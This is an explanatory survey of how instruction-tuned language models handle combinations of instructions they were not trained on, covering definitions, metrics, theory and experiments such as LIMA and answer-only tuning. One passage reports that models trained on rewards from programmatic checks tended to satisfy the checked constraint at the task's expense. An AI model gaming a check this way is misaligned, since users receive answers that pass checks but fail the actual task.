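# How instruction-tuned language models respond to combinations of instructions they were not trained on

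## Instruction tuning and what counts as an unseen combination

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To build an assistant, developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then train it further on instructions and good responses to them. This further training can cover only some of the things people ask for, and people often ask for several at once. Compositional generalisation means responding correctly to a request whose parts each appeared in training, but never together.

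Suppose a developer tunes a model on factual questions with plain answers and, separately, on requests to write like a pirate, such as a pirate's letter home. A user then asks what causes the tides and wants the answer in pirate speech. OpenAI's current guide for developers contains a close relative of this prompt, which pairs the instruction "Talk like a pirate." with a question about semicolons in JavaScript. The model could respond to the tides prompt in several ways:

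- It follows both instructions and explains, in pirate speech, that the moon's gravity raises the tides with some help from the sun's.
- It follows only the question and gives the same explanation in plain English.
- It follows only the request for a register (the level or manner of language asked for), with lively pirate talk that never reaches the cause of the tides.
- It gives a wrong answer in the right voice and blames the wind.
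- It produces incoherent text.

Anyone who checks only for pirate speech will count a wrong answer in that style as a success.

### From predicting text to following instructions

Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text. Given the question about tides, a base model may answer it or continue with another exam question, because questions on web pages often come in lists. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes such behaviour to the training objective, since predicting text from the internet is a different goal from doing what a user asks.

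In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) used the term "instruction tuning" for further training on 62 existing datasets. They wrote ten templates for each dataset that phrased its task as an instruction. This is training by imitation, which makes the supplied response more probable. The term now often also covers training by reward, in which the model writes its own responses and training makes the ones that score highly more probable.

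OpenAI used both methods for InstructGPT, the model that Ouyang and colleagues described. It fine-tuned its base model, GPT-3, on human demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked alternative outputs, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their preferences. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly.

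Developers can do without the reward model for instructions that a program can check. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) wrote short functions that test whether an answer meets a constraint, such as a maximum number of sentences, and used the weighted sum of the results as the reward. Training on prompts with up to six constraints improved scores even on test prompts with fewer. A model tuned this way has already been trained on many combinations, so findings from models tuned on one instruction at a time may not apply to it.

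A prompt category is a type of instruction in the training data. InstructGPT's categories are a historical example. Contractors labelled 45.6% of the prompts in one of its datasets as generation, 12.4% as open question answering, 11.2% as brainstorming, 8.4% as chat, 6.6% as rewriting and 4.2% as summarisation. The rest were classification, extraction and a few other categories. The tides question belongs under open question answering and the pirate's letter under generation. But labels this coarse can hide combinations. One sample prompt, labelled only as chat, sets up a bot called Marv that combines factual question answering with a sarcastic register. Someone who wants to know whether a combination is missing from the data has to look at the prompts themselves.

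### New wordings, new tasks and new combinations

Researchers run three different tests of how models handle unfamiliar instructions, and success on one does not guarantee success on another.

One test keeps the task and changes the wording, for example from "write like a pirate" to "answer as a buccaneer would". Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, asked graduate students to write new instructions for familiar types of task, such as multiple-choice questions. The five models in their main comparison lost 2.2 to 5.6 points of accuracy overall. In a closer look at one of them, an instruction from the tuning data for the wrong task worked better on average than a suitable instruction with new wording. The models had 3 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and are small and old by current standards,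 so the size of the loss is of historical interest. Wording still matters in experiments, because if a model fails on a pirate prompt with unfamiliar phrasing, the phrasing may be the cause.

Another test withholds a whole kind of task. Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as unseen only if tuning had included nothing from the same cluster of tasks. Their tuned model beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given worked examples. In *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 tasks of 76 types and reserved 154 of them, from 12 types, for evaluation. On the English evaluation tasks, their tuned model scored 62.0 for overlap with reference answers, compared with 30.2 for an untuned model of the same size.

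Reward training gives similar results. In *VerIF* (2025), training on five types of constraint also improved performance on most of the other types in IFEval, a widely used benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Pyatkin and colleagues built a harder test from 58 new constraints, such as a two-to-one ratio of statements to questions. Their training raised one model's score on this test from 28.9 to about 45. The same model reached 92.2 on IFEval, whose constraints were in its training data. A low score on new constraints doesn't necessarily show that a model has trouble combining instructions, because it may be unable to meet the new constraint even on its own.

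A test of new combinations uses only parts the model has already learned. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) classifies compositional generalisation and generalisation across tasks as separate types. It defines compositionality as the ability to recombine learned elements systematically, so that new inputs built from those elements get the correct output. The tides prompt tests this ability only if the model can already answer the question plainly and write like a pirate.

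### Defining a withheld combination

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, give an exact definition. They worked with attributes of a text, such as sentiment and tense, but the definition suits instructions equally well. Let *C* be the set of all combinations that take one element from each aspect. An experimenter splits *C* into a trained part *T* and a withheld part *W* such that:

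- *T* and *W* together make up *C*;
- *T* and *W* have no combination in common;
- every element of every combination in *W* also occurs in some combination in *T*.

An unseen combination is a member of *W*. The third condition separates a new combination from a new task. A small grid of topics and registers shows how it works:

| Topic | Plain | Formal | Pirate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the tides | trained | trained | withheld |
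| Cause of volcanic eruptions | trained | withheld | withheld |
| Story of a treasure island | withheld | trained | trained |

The training data includes the tides in two registers and pirate speech in the treasure story, so the withheld combination of tides and pirate speech meets the definition. If the experimenter also withheld the pirate version of the treasure story, no training example would use pirate speech, and the tides prompt would test a new register.

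Whether a combination counts as unseen also depends on how finely the experimenter divides the elements. Suppose training included the explanation of volcanoes in pirate speech. An explanation of the tides in pirate speech would still be an unseen combination of topic and register, but not of prompt categories, because the model would have practised answering a factual question in pirate speech. This is probably an easier test than one where the combination of categories is also new, and two studies that both report results on "unseen combinations" may differ in this way.

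Experiments also differ in how many combinations they withhold. With three topics and three registers, an experimenter can train on eight of the nine combinations or on as few as three, as long as every topic and every register appears in training. Zhong and colleagues tested both extremes, as well as splits that withhold half of the combinations, and found that accuracy generally fell on withheld combinations.

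### Why training cannot include every combination

Coverage is how much of the space of possible combinations the training data contains. With *N* instructions to choose from, the number of different sets of *k* instructions is "*N* choose *k*":

*N*! / (*k*! × (*N* − *k*)!)

Fifty instructions give 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and 2,118,760 sets of five. If each of the roughly 13,000 demonstration prompts for InstructGPT had contained a different set of five, they would have covered about 0.6% of the possible sets, and an even smaller share of the combinations of instructions and topics.

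The number of combinations also makes exhaustive evaluation impractical. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 15 instructions and 216 writing tasks. Fifteen instructions yield 3,003 sets of five, so testing just those sets on every task would take 648,648 prompts. The benchmark has 2,160 prompts for all set sizes from one to ten. These counts somewhat overstate the problem, because some instructions conflict (all capitals and all lower case, for instance) and the benchmark excludes sets that contain such conflicts. Even so, a model that handles arbitrary requests well must be doing something other than recalling each combination from its tuning data.

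### Separable and chained combinations

In a separable combination, each instruction governs a different aspect of one answer. In the tides prompt, for example, the question fixes the content and the request for pirate speech fixes the register. In a chained combination, one step uses the result of another. An example is "Name the body that chiefly causes the tides, then say who first walked on it." A model that names the sun at the first step cannot sensibly complete the second.

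Published terms are similar to these but don't match them exactly. In *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) distinguish "And", where an output must satisfy several constraints at once, from "Chain", where it must complete several tasks in order. A later task in a chain may or may not depend on an earlier one. In their example, a model must give the year the Mona Lisa was created, then the background, then the painting's impact, and it could write those three parts independently.

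Xu, Shi and Liang (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, distinguish composing by parts, where one function applies to *x* and another to *y*, from composing by steps, *f*(*g*(*x*)). They call a task separable when its operations act on different parts of the input. Turning "684 cat" into "685 CAT" is separable because one rule applies to the number and the other to the word. Given examples of only the single rules, the largest Llama 2 model got 97% of these items right. It got 37% right when it had to both swap two words and capitalise them, although it did each operation almost perfectly on its own.

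Swapping and capitalising give the same result in either order, and they control different aspects of the output: word order and letter case. The combination is therefore separable under the definition based on aspects of the answer, yet the model mostly failed at it. The task used invented symbols, which makes it quite different from a request in ordinary English, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Still, the result shows that models can fail at separable combinations.

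### Two measures of success

Per-instruction success is the share of individual instructions that a model satisfies, averaged over prompts. Joint success is the share of prompts on which it satisfies every instruction at once. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the answer to prompt *i* satisfies instruction *j*, and 0 otherwise. For *m* prompts with *n* instructions each, Harada and colleagues write the two measures as:

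- per-instruction success = (1/*mn*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ
- joint success = (1/*m*) Σᵢ Πⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ

The product in the joint measure drops to zero as soon as one instruction fails. Here are five imaginary answers to the tides prompt:

| Answer | Correct cause | Pirate speech | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | no | yes | no |
| 5 | no | no | no |

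The answers satisfy six of ten instructions, so per-instruction success is 60%. Only two of the five satisfy both, so joint success is 40%.

Both measures remain in use. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports them for IFEval's 541 prompts, which contain 834 instructions in total. The two figures stay fairly close at about one and a half instructions per prompt, but the gap grows quickly as instructions are added. A model that satisfies each of ten instructions 90% of the time, with independent failures, satisfies all ten on only about 35% of prompts (0.9¹⁰). A fall in joint success therefore shows that instructions interfere with one another only if the joint rate is lower than expected from the success rates on single instructions.

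Both measures are limited by what the evaluator checks. IFEval has programs that check its constraints but none that check the underlying task, so similar scoring would give full marks to an answer that sounds like a pirate but wrongly blames the wind. This gap matters more for models trained with rewards based on such checks. Pyatkin and colleagues found that their trained models tended to prioritize the constraint over the task, for example when asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word.

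### Unseen in fine-tuning and unseen in pretraining

A combination that is missing from the tuning data may still be common in the pretraining text. The web has plenty of pirate speech and explanations of the tides, and it may well have pages that combine them. A model that explains the tides well in pirate speech could be joining two separately learned skills or drawing on examples from pretraining. The pretraining data already contains much of what tuning seems to teach. Hupkes and colleagues point out that experimenters can monitor the relation between fine-tuning and test data even when they don't control the pretraining corpus.

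Even the tuning data for released models are often unavailable. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether InstructGPT's training overlapped with their test tasks, because OpenAI had not published the data. A prompt modelled on the pirate example in OpenAI's guide would be a poor test of a current model, since similar material may have been in its pretraining or tuning data. To avoid this problem, Xu and colleagues used invented notation. This made it very unlikely that a model had already seen their test items, though they could not rule it out.

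## Theory of when separately learned parts can be combined

In the simplest explanation of success on an unseen combination of instructions, the base model already gives some probability to every possible response, including a correct account of the tides in pirate speech. Fine-tuning on an instruction makes some responses more probable and others less. If the effects of two instructions on these probabilities multiply, the model can follow both without having been trained on them together.

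### Multiplying the effects of two instructions

Let *x* be the question about the tides, *y* a response, *a* the instruction to be accurate and *b* the instruction to write like a pirate. Assume that *a* and *b* are independent given *x* and *y*. In other words, for someone who already knows the question and the response, learning that the prompt contained *a* gives no further clue about whether it contained *b*. Bayes' rule then gives:

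*p*(*y* | *x*, *a*, *b*) ∝ *p*(*y* | *x*) · *p*(*a* | *x*, *y*) · *p*(*b* | *x*, *y*)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need scaling to add up to 1. Bayes' rule for one instruction alone makes *p*(*a* | *x*, *y*) proportional to *p*(*y* | *x*, *a*) / *p*(*y* | *x*), and the same holds for *b*. Substituting both gives the product formula:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *a*, *b*) ∝ *p*(*y* | *x*) · [*p*(*y* | *x*, *a*) / *p*(*y* | *x*)] · [*p*(*y* | *x*, *b*) / *p*(*y* | *x*)]

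Each bracket is the factor by which one instruction changes the probability of the response. A model could learn each factor from examples that contain only that instruction.

Here is an imaginary case with four possible responses:

| Response | Base model | "Be accurate" | "Pirate" | Both, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | .45 | .81 | .05 | .09 |
| Correct, pirate | .05 | .09 | .45 | .81 |
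| Wrong, plain | .45 | .09 | .05 | .01 |
| Wrong, pirate | .05 | .01 | .45 | .09 |

For the correct pirate answer, the calculation is .05 × (.09/.05) × (.45/.05) = .05 × 1.8 × 9 = .81. Each instruction works 90% of the time on its own, and the two work together 81% of the time, which is 90% of 90%.

This tidy result depends on the base model, in which pirate answers are wrong no more often than plain ones. Suppose instead that nine out of ten pirate answers are wrong, perhaps because most pirate text on the web is comedy. The base model still gets half of its answers right and still writes a tenth of them in pirate speech, and the two instructions change the probabilities by the same factors as before:

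| Response | Base model | "Be accurate" | "Pirate" | Both, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | .49 | .882 | .054 | .23 |
| Correct, pirate | .01 | .018 | .090 | .38 |
| Wrong, plain | .41 | .082 | .046 | .02 |
| Wrong, pirate | .09 | .018 | .810 | .38 |

Each instruction still works 90% of the time on its own, so multiplying the success rates again gives 81%. But the formula now gives only 38%, and a wrong pirate answer is as likely as a correct one.

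The tuning data can cause a similar problem. Suppose the original base model is tuned on data in which every accurate answer is in plain English. The model may then learn to treat accuracy and plain English as one thing, so that "be accurate" gives probabilities of .89, .01, .09 and .01. The formula then gives the correct pirate answer a probability of only .31. The effects would combine well only if the accuracy data did not change the model's register.

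The product formula is sufficient for a sensible answer to an unseen combination, but a neural network may not compute anything like it. Language models also generate text one token at a time, and multiplying the separate instructions' probabilities for each next token does not generally give the same result as multiplying their probabilities for whole responses.

### Models that can only add

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Apart from a constant, the log probability under both instructions is log *p*(*y* | *x*, *a*) + log *p*(*y* | *x*, *b*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*). One class of models has to add in this way on new combinations, whatever the task requires, as Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) proved in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*

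Their theorem is about kernel models, which predict the output for a new input from its similarity to each training input. Kernel models are much simpler than language models, but under certain conditions they accurately describe how neural networks learn during fine-tuning. The theorem assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. "Tides, pirate" would then be exactly as similar to "tides, plain" as to "volcanoes, pirate". For an input with components *z*₁ and *z*₂, the model's output is:

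- *f*₁(*z*₁) + *f*₂(*z*₂) + *f*₁₂(*z*₁, *z*₂) if the pair was in the training data;
- *f*₁(*z*₁) + *f*₂(*z*₂) if it was not.

The pair term *f*₁₂ lets the model memorise any training set, but it contributes nothing to the output for a new pair. The theorem is about models that output a single number, so it does not directly cover text. But suppose that number is the log score of one particular response, and the training data contains the question alone, the question with *a* and the question with *b*. If the pair terms are zero, adding the components reproduces the product formula.

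In practice the pair terms are rarely zero, and Lippl and Stachenfeld call the resulting error a memorisation leak. In one of their tasks, the model adds two symbols with hidden values from −4 to 4. Training includes only pairs in which at least one value is zero. If each symbol accounts for 40% of the model's representation and the pair for the other 20%, the model gets every training example right but outputs two thirds of the true sum on new pairs. For 3 and 4, it outputs about 4.7 instead of 7. If training also includes every pair that contains a 1 or a −1, the output for 3 and 4 rises to 6.

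Another failure, shortcut bias, comes from correlations in the training data. In a second task, a context symbol determines which of two features gives the right answer. In the hardest version, the context symbol alone predicted two thirds of the training answers, and the model relied on it instead of learning the rule. Tuning data could create a similar shortcut if nearly all factual questions had plain answers, because the topic would then predict the register.

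These models cannot solve some tasks, however good the data is. For example, they cannot infer that A matches C from the facts that A matches B and B matches C, because adding a separate value for each item cannot express whether the two items match.

Lippl and Stachenfeld found the memorisation leak and the shortcut bias in several kinds of deep image network too, including vision transformers. They did not test language models.

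### Which combinations have to be in the training data

Adding scores also shows why having every part appear somewhere in training is not enough. Suppose the tuning data has factual questions only in plain and formal English, and stories only in pirate and archaic speech. Every topic and register appears, so a factual answer in pirate speech meets the definition of an unseen combination.

Suppose we add a constant *c* to the score of every factual topic and subtract *c* from the scores of plain and formal English. Every prediction on the training data stays the same, but the prediction for a factual question in pirate speech changes by *c*. The training data is therefore compatible with any score for that combination. A single bridging example, such as a story in formal English, removes the ambiguity.

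Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, call this requirement connected support, meaning that no group of parts may appear only in isolation from the rest. They proved that it is necessary for a family of artificial tasks that they call hyperteachers. Each task is a small neural network whose weights are the sum of a few matrices from a shared stock. Without connected support, several hyperteachers produce identical training data, so no learner can identify the right one.

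With suitable data, ordinary networks did very well on these tasks. Redhardt and colleagues built each task from three matrices out of a set of 16 and specified the task to the network in six different ways. On withheld tasks, the networks' outputs explained nearly all of the variation in the correct outputs when a sentence named the matrices, and 97% when worked examples replaced the description. Performance did not suffer when a few matrices appeared especially often, but it dropped noticeably when a few were rare.

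They also proved that a network can approximate all the tasks in a hyperteacher family with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of matrices. Memorising each task separately would take a number that grows exponentially, so the general solution needs far fewer neurons when there are many matrices. But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and whether training reliably finds them remains an open question.

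Larger networks generalised better in these experiments when they had enough data. But in *COGITAO* (2025), a set of visual reasoning tasks, increasing models from 1 million to 25 million parameters made no noticeable difference on unseen combinations. All of these networks are tiny compared with language models, so neither result is strong evidence of how scale affects an assistant.

### What pretraining can supply

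The tuning data in the pirate example contains no examples that connect factual questions with pirate letters. If the model still explains the tides in pirate speech, the connection probably comes from pretraining.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that pretraining can produce competence at combinations that the pretraining text never included. Their theory makes three main assumptions:

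- Understanding a piece of text takes a fixed number of skills, *k*, and nature draws those skills at random.
- Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a piece, and its errors on them closely follow its excess loss. This is the part of its prediction error that goes beyond the natural unpredictability of text.
- Excess loss falls with scale as experiments have found, roughly halving each time the model and its training data grow tenfold.

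A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on questions about texts that require that skill. Its competence on a pair of skills is its success rate on questions about texts that require both.

The proof starts from the share of texts that the model gets wrong and allows for the worst case, since these errors could fall on any texts. But because each text draws on a random mix of skills, a small set of misunderstood texts cannot include a large share of the texts for many different skills. Low overall error therefore guarantees reasonable competence on most skills.

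To extend this guarantee to pairs of skills, Arora and Goyal join the texts two at a time. A joined text counts as an error if the model gets either half wrong, which at most doubles the error rate. The joined text also contains twice as many skills, which they regroup into *k* random pairs. If the loss falls by half, it cancels the doubling, and the guarantee for pairs becomes as good as the guarantee for single skills was before the loss fell.

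If a model is good at single skills, a model ten times larger, trained on ten times the data, should be about as good at pairs. Another tenfold increase in both should bring sets of four to the same level, and a third should do the same for sets of eight. In an example from Arora and Goyal, a model becomes competent at each of 10,000 skills after training on 10 billion tokens (pieces of words). A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens would handle most sets of eight competently. There are about 10³² ways to choose eight skills in order, so the training text could contain only a tiny fraction of them.

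This is the most direct theoretical reason to expect a base model to handle combinations it has never seen, but it depends heavily on the assumption of random mixing. Writers do not choose a topic and a register independently. If hardly anyone explains tides in pirate speech, or if those who do are joking, the assumption fails for just the kind of combination in question. The theory also covers only text from the same distribution as the training data, leaves out fine-tuning, and measures understanding through multiple-choice questions, not the ability to write. Even within those limits, the model may not learn some combinations.

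### Why chained combinations are harder

A reader can judge whether an answer is in pirate speech without knowing what causes the tides, so the product formula is plausible for separable combinations. If a model replies only "Neil Armstrong" to the chained prompt about who first walked on the body that chiefly causes the tides, a reader must solve the first step before judging the second. If it writes "The moon. Neil Armstrong.", a reader can check each step separately. Theoretical results therefore differ greatly depending on whether a chain's intermediate answers are written out.

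*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks whose intermediate results are hidden. The basic task takes three symbols and returns *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*₁, *x*₂), *x*₃), where both functions are random lookup tables. The model receives only the inputs and the final output.

One way to learn such a task is to notice which fragments are interchangeable. Questions about astronauts, mass or distance have the same answer whether they use "the main cause of the tides" or "the Earth's natural satellite". After finding enough shared contexts, a learner can swap one phrase for the other in new questions. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalisation through such swaps. A pattern matcher can handle only inputs it can reach from a training example through a series of swaps.

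They then calculated how much data this takes. If there are *n* symbols and the learner needs *k* shared contexts before it treats two fragments as equivalent, the number of training examples must grow roughly as *n* to the power 2.5 − 0.5/*k*. For *k* = 2 the exponent is 2.25, and experiments with transformers gave 2.26. The measured exponent stayed about the same from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. With 50 symbols, the models had to train on about 20,000 of the roughly 61,000 eligible combinations before they could handle the rest.

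Additive tasks need far less data. If topic and register contribute separate scores that are added together, 99 suitably connected examples are enough to determine the scores for all 2,500 combinations of 50 topics and 50 registers. The tasks are too different to calculate exactly how much data additive structure saves.

Chains are even harder when one piece of information is needed at two steps. In "Name the capital of France, then translate that name into the country's main language", France determines both the city and the language. Chang and colleagues found that models fell short on tasks with this structure even when training included nearly every eligible combination. Writing out the intermediate result improved accuracy but did not solve the problem.

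These limits apply only to learners that rely on pattern matching. Random lookup tables are designed to exclude other regularities that a model could use. In ordinary language, for example, the same fact can serve as either step of a chain, and a model that reuses it in both places could do better than the limit.

The theoretical result is much more optimistic when a task's steps are written out. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers tasks with *T* steps and *D* possible operations at each step, so there are *D*^*T* possible tasks. It proves that a suitable learner needs only about *D* ln(100*DT*) randomly chosen training tasks to handle nearly all of them. With ten operations and five steps, 86 training tasks are enough for nearly all 100,000.

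The number is so small because the learner only has to see each operation once at each step. The chance that *n* random tasks miss a particular operation at a particular step is at most *e*^(−*n*/*D*). There are *DT* pairs of operation and step, so with *D* ln(100*DT*) tasks the chance of missing any pair is at most 1%.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The training data must include the output of every step, with unlimited examples of each task, and those outputs must be enough to tell the operations apart. The learner also needs examples of the new task at test time, whereas a user who asks for pirate speech usually gives none. The theorem proves that some learner succeeds, but it doesn't establish whether a transformer would.

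In one of their experiments, Abedsoltan and colleagues trained a transformer to work out from examples which two positions in a string of ten bits mattered, and then say whether those two bits differed. On pairs of positions withheld from training, it did only slightly better than chance when it answered directly, but nearly perfectly when it wrote out the intermediate step. Training on almost all of the tasks could still leave the model unable to handle the rest if the training tasks were badly chosen.

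*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some earlier successes with hidden steps were not evidence that models had combined what they learned, because two different chains can give the same answer. For instance, if the most common letter in a string is a vowel, "keep the vowels, then find the most common letter" gives the same answer as the two steps in reverse order. A model that has learned one chain can then pass a test on the other without combining anything.

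Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers on some chains of simple functions and tested them on others. When no test chain was equivalent to a training chain, the accuracy of models trained only on final outputs dropped to nearly zero. Models trained on every step also got worse as functions appeared in unfamiliar positions or next to unfamiliar functions. The same problem can arise in tests of register. If a model writes the same text for "formal" and "professional", withholding the professional answers from training does not make them a test of a new combination.

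Even a few chained examples can help a larger model. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model solved none of the two-step test tasks without two-step training examples. With 250 of them, it solved about a third, counting a task as solved if at least one of 64 attempts succeeded. Success on some operations stayed at zero. He, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that longer chains also give errors more chances to accumulate.

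### An early test with examples in the prompt

The comparison of composing by parts and by steps that Xu and colleagues made in 2024 involved no fine-tuning. They put ten worked examples of single rules in the prompt, followed by an item that required two. As a control, they gave ten examples of the combination itself. These are some of the results for the largest Llama 2 model, in per cent correct:

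| Rules | Composition | Each rule alone | Both, from single-rule examples | Both, from combined examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise a word; add one to a number | by parts | 99 and 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Put a verb in the past tense; add one to a number | by parts | 100 and 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Swap two words; put verbs in the past tense | by steps | 100 and 99 | 62 | 98 |
| Capitalise; add two numbers written as words | by steps | 99 and 99 | 44 | 100 |
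| Capitalise; swap two words | by steps | 100 and 100 | 37 | 100 |
| Find a remainder; add two numbers and one more | by steps | 43 and 90 | 1 | 12 |

The model did best when the rules applied to different parts of the input. In most of the other cases, it scored 98% or more after seeing combined examples, so it could perform the combination but did not work it out from the single rules. The arithmetic in the last row is weaker evidence because the model was already poor at finding remainders, and combined examples barely helped.

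Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with a theorem about a much simpler model, a single layer of linear attention (attention is the mechanism that lets a transformer relate different parts of a text). The theorem applies when two tasks depend on different dimensions of the input's internal representation, those dimensions are nearly uncorrelated, and the examples for each task vary only in that task's dimensions. Under these conditions, the model's accuracy when given both sets of examples is at least the sum of its accuracies when given each set alone. If the dimensions overlap, the second set adds nothing in some cases. Accuracy here is an average over tasks, much like per-instruction success, so joint success may be low even when the conditions hold.

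Which side of this divide the tides prompt falls on is unclear. Pirate speech and physics both affect the same sentences, just as capitalising and swapping both apply to the same words. Under the theorem, the answer depends on whether the model represents content and register separately inside, for example as nearly perpendicular directions. This can't be determined from the wording of the prompt.

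### Predictions for language models

None of these theorems covers a modern assistant, but together they suggest several things to look for:

- Two separable instructions that each succeed 90% of the time should succeed together about 81% of the time. A much lower figure would suggest that the aspects are entangled in the base model or in the tuning data.
- A register that often accompanies false or joking text on the web should make answers less accurate, even when the prompt also asks for accuracy.
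- For the same number of examples, tuning data with bridges between its groups should work better than data without them. The difference should be small where pretraining already provides the bridge, so an invented register would make a sharper test than pirate speech.
- If language is just another separable aspect of an answer, a model tuned on instructions in English should also follow them in other languages that it knows from pretraining.
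- Practice on single steps should not be enough for chained combinations whose intermediate results stay hidden. Written steps and chained examples should help more than a larger model does.
- When a model handles unseen combinations well, its internal activations should reveal which instructions it is following. Redhardt and colleagues found this in their artificial tasks, where networks that generalised better also let a simple linear decoder identify the parts of a task more accurately.

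## Experiments on what fine-tuning adds to a pretrained model

If a base model can already combine content with register, fine-tuning only has to make it answer as an assistant. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a broader version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gains almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use when responding to users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

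"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested whether a model learns most of its abilities in pretraining by fine-tuning a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated its answers as equal to or better than those of GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, in 43% of cases. Of 50 answers examined more closely, 44 met the requirements of the prompt. One prompt, which resembled no task in the tuning data, asked for a stand-up routine about an electricity company in the style of the comedian George Carlin. The model, whose pretraining text very probably included plenty of Carlin's material, wrote a passable imitation that stayed on the subject.

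The model did worse when a prompt specified the structure of the answer. Asked for a marketing plan with five named sections, it wrote a plan with different sections. The researchers then added six training examples with structural requirements, none of them a marketing plan, and the retrained model used all five headings. Six examples can hardly teach a model to organise documents, so the ability probably came from pretraining. But without those examples, the model failed at this combination of content and structure. The evidence is limited because the researchers tried only a few such prompts.

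### Training on answers without instructions

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, trained two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on 1,030 examples from the LIMA data, with every instruction replaced by an empty string. The models could therefore learn what an assistant's answers look like, but not which answer belongs to which request.

A language model compared each model's answers with those of the same base model tuned on the full examples, correcting for length. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons after training on answers alone, and 2.4% with no tuning. OLMo-7B won 43.7% and 4.7%, respectively.

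Two controls ruled out simple explanations. The word "assistant" in the prompt template might have cued the model to follow instructions, but Llama still won 41.8% of comparisons with meaningless labels in the template. Nearly a tenth of the training answers began by rephrasing the question, which could have taught the model the missing link between questions and answers. After rewriting those answers, Hewitt and colleagues got almost the same result for OLMo.

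They also measured how often a model gives the correct answer to an instruction a higher probability than the answer to another instruction. The base Llama model did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. The base model can therefore match answers to instructions, but it gives even higher probability to text that isn't an answer, such as another question. This fits the product formula, in which tuning supplies a factor that favours answers in general and the base model supplies the match with the instruction.

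An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, repeated the experiment on newer models and included a test of prompts with several requirements. These are the per-instruction success rates, in per cent, with Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 examples:

| Model | Untuned | Tuned on answers only | Tuned on instructions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 69 | 77 |
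| Gemma-2-9B | 28 | 74 | 79 |
| Mistral-7B | 34 | 71 | 75 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21 | 60 | 68 |

Tuning on answers alone produced 80 to 90% of the improvement. The rest seems to come partly from following the details of a prompt more closely. One prompt asked for exam questions, each followed by keywords in brackets and separated by semicolons. The model tuned only on answers put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas. Small gaps like this matter more when a response must meet every requirement. If a prompt had five requirements and failures were independent, Llama's 69% and 77% would correspond to meeting all five about 16% and 27% of the time.

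Base models can also match the kind of answer to the kind of request. An and colleagues added 500 refusals to the training answers, again without the unsafe requests they answered. Gemma-2-9B then refused 88% of unsafe requests, compared with 42% without the added refusals and 92% when training included the requests. The method worked less well for Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 62% after training on answers only and 91% after training on requests paired with answers.

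### Training on one narrow task

Perhaps the models needed to see a wide range of good answers. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by tuning the two base models on a single task at a time and then giving them the same general test prompts. The table shows win rates against the fully instruction-tuned versions, with the results for answers alone for comparison:

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
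|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| School maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| General answers without instructions | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |

A model fine-tuned only on poems could explain in prose how the US states got their names. Its answers were much worse than a fully tuned model's but far better than the base model's.

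Some features of the narrow task's training data did appear in other answers. The recipe model began its answer about the states with a hyphen, as every training recipe began with a hyphenated list of ingredients. The maths model answered most requests in ordinary prose but often finished with four hash marks and a number, the notation that ends each training solution. It adopted the full style of the maths data only for questions that closely resembled the training problems. The chess model replied to almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because nearly all chess games open with one of a few moves, which makes the first tokens very predictable.

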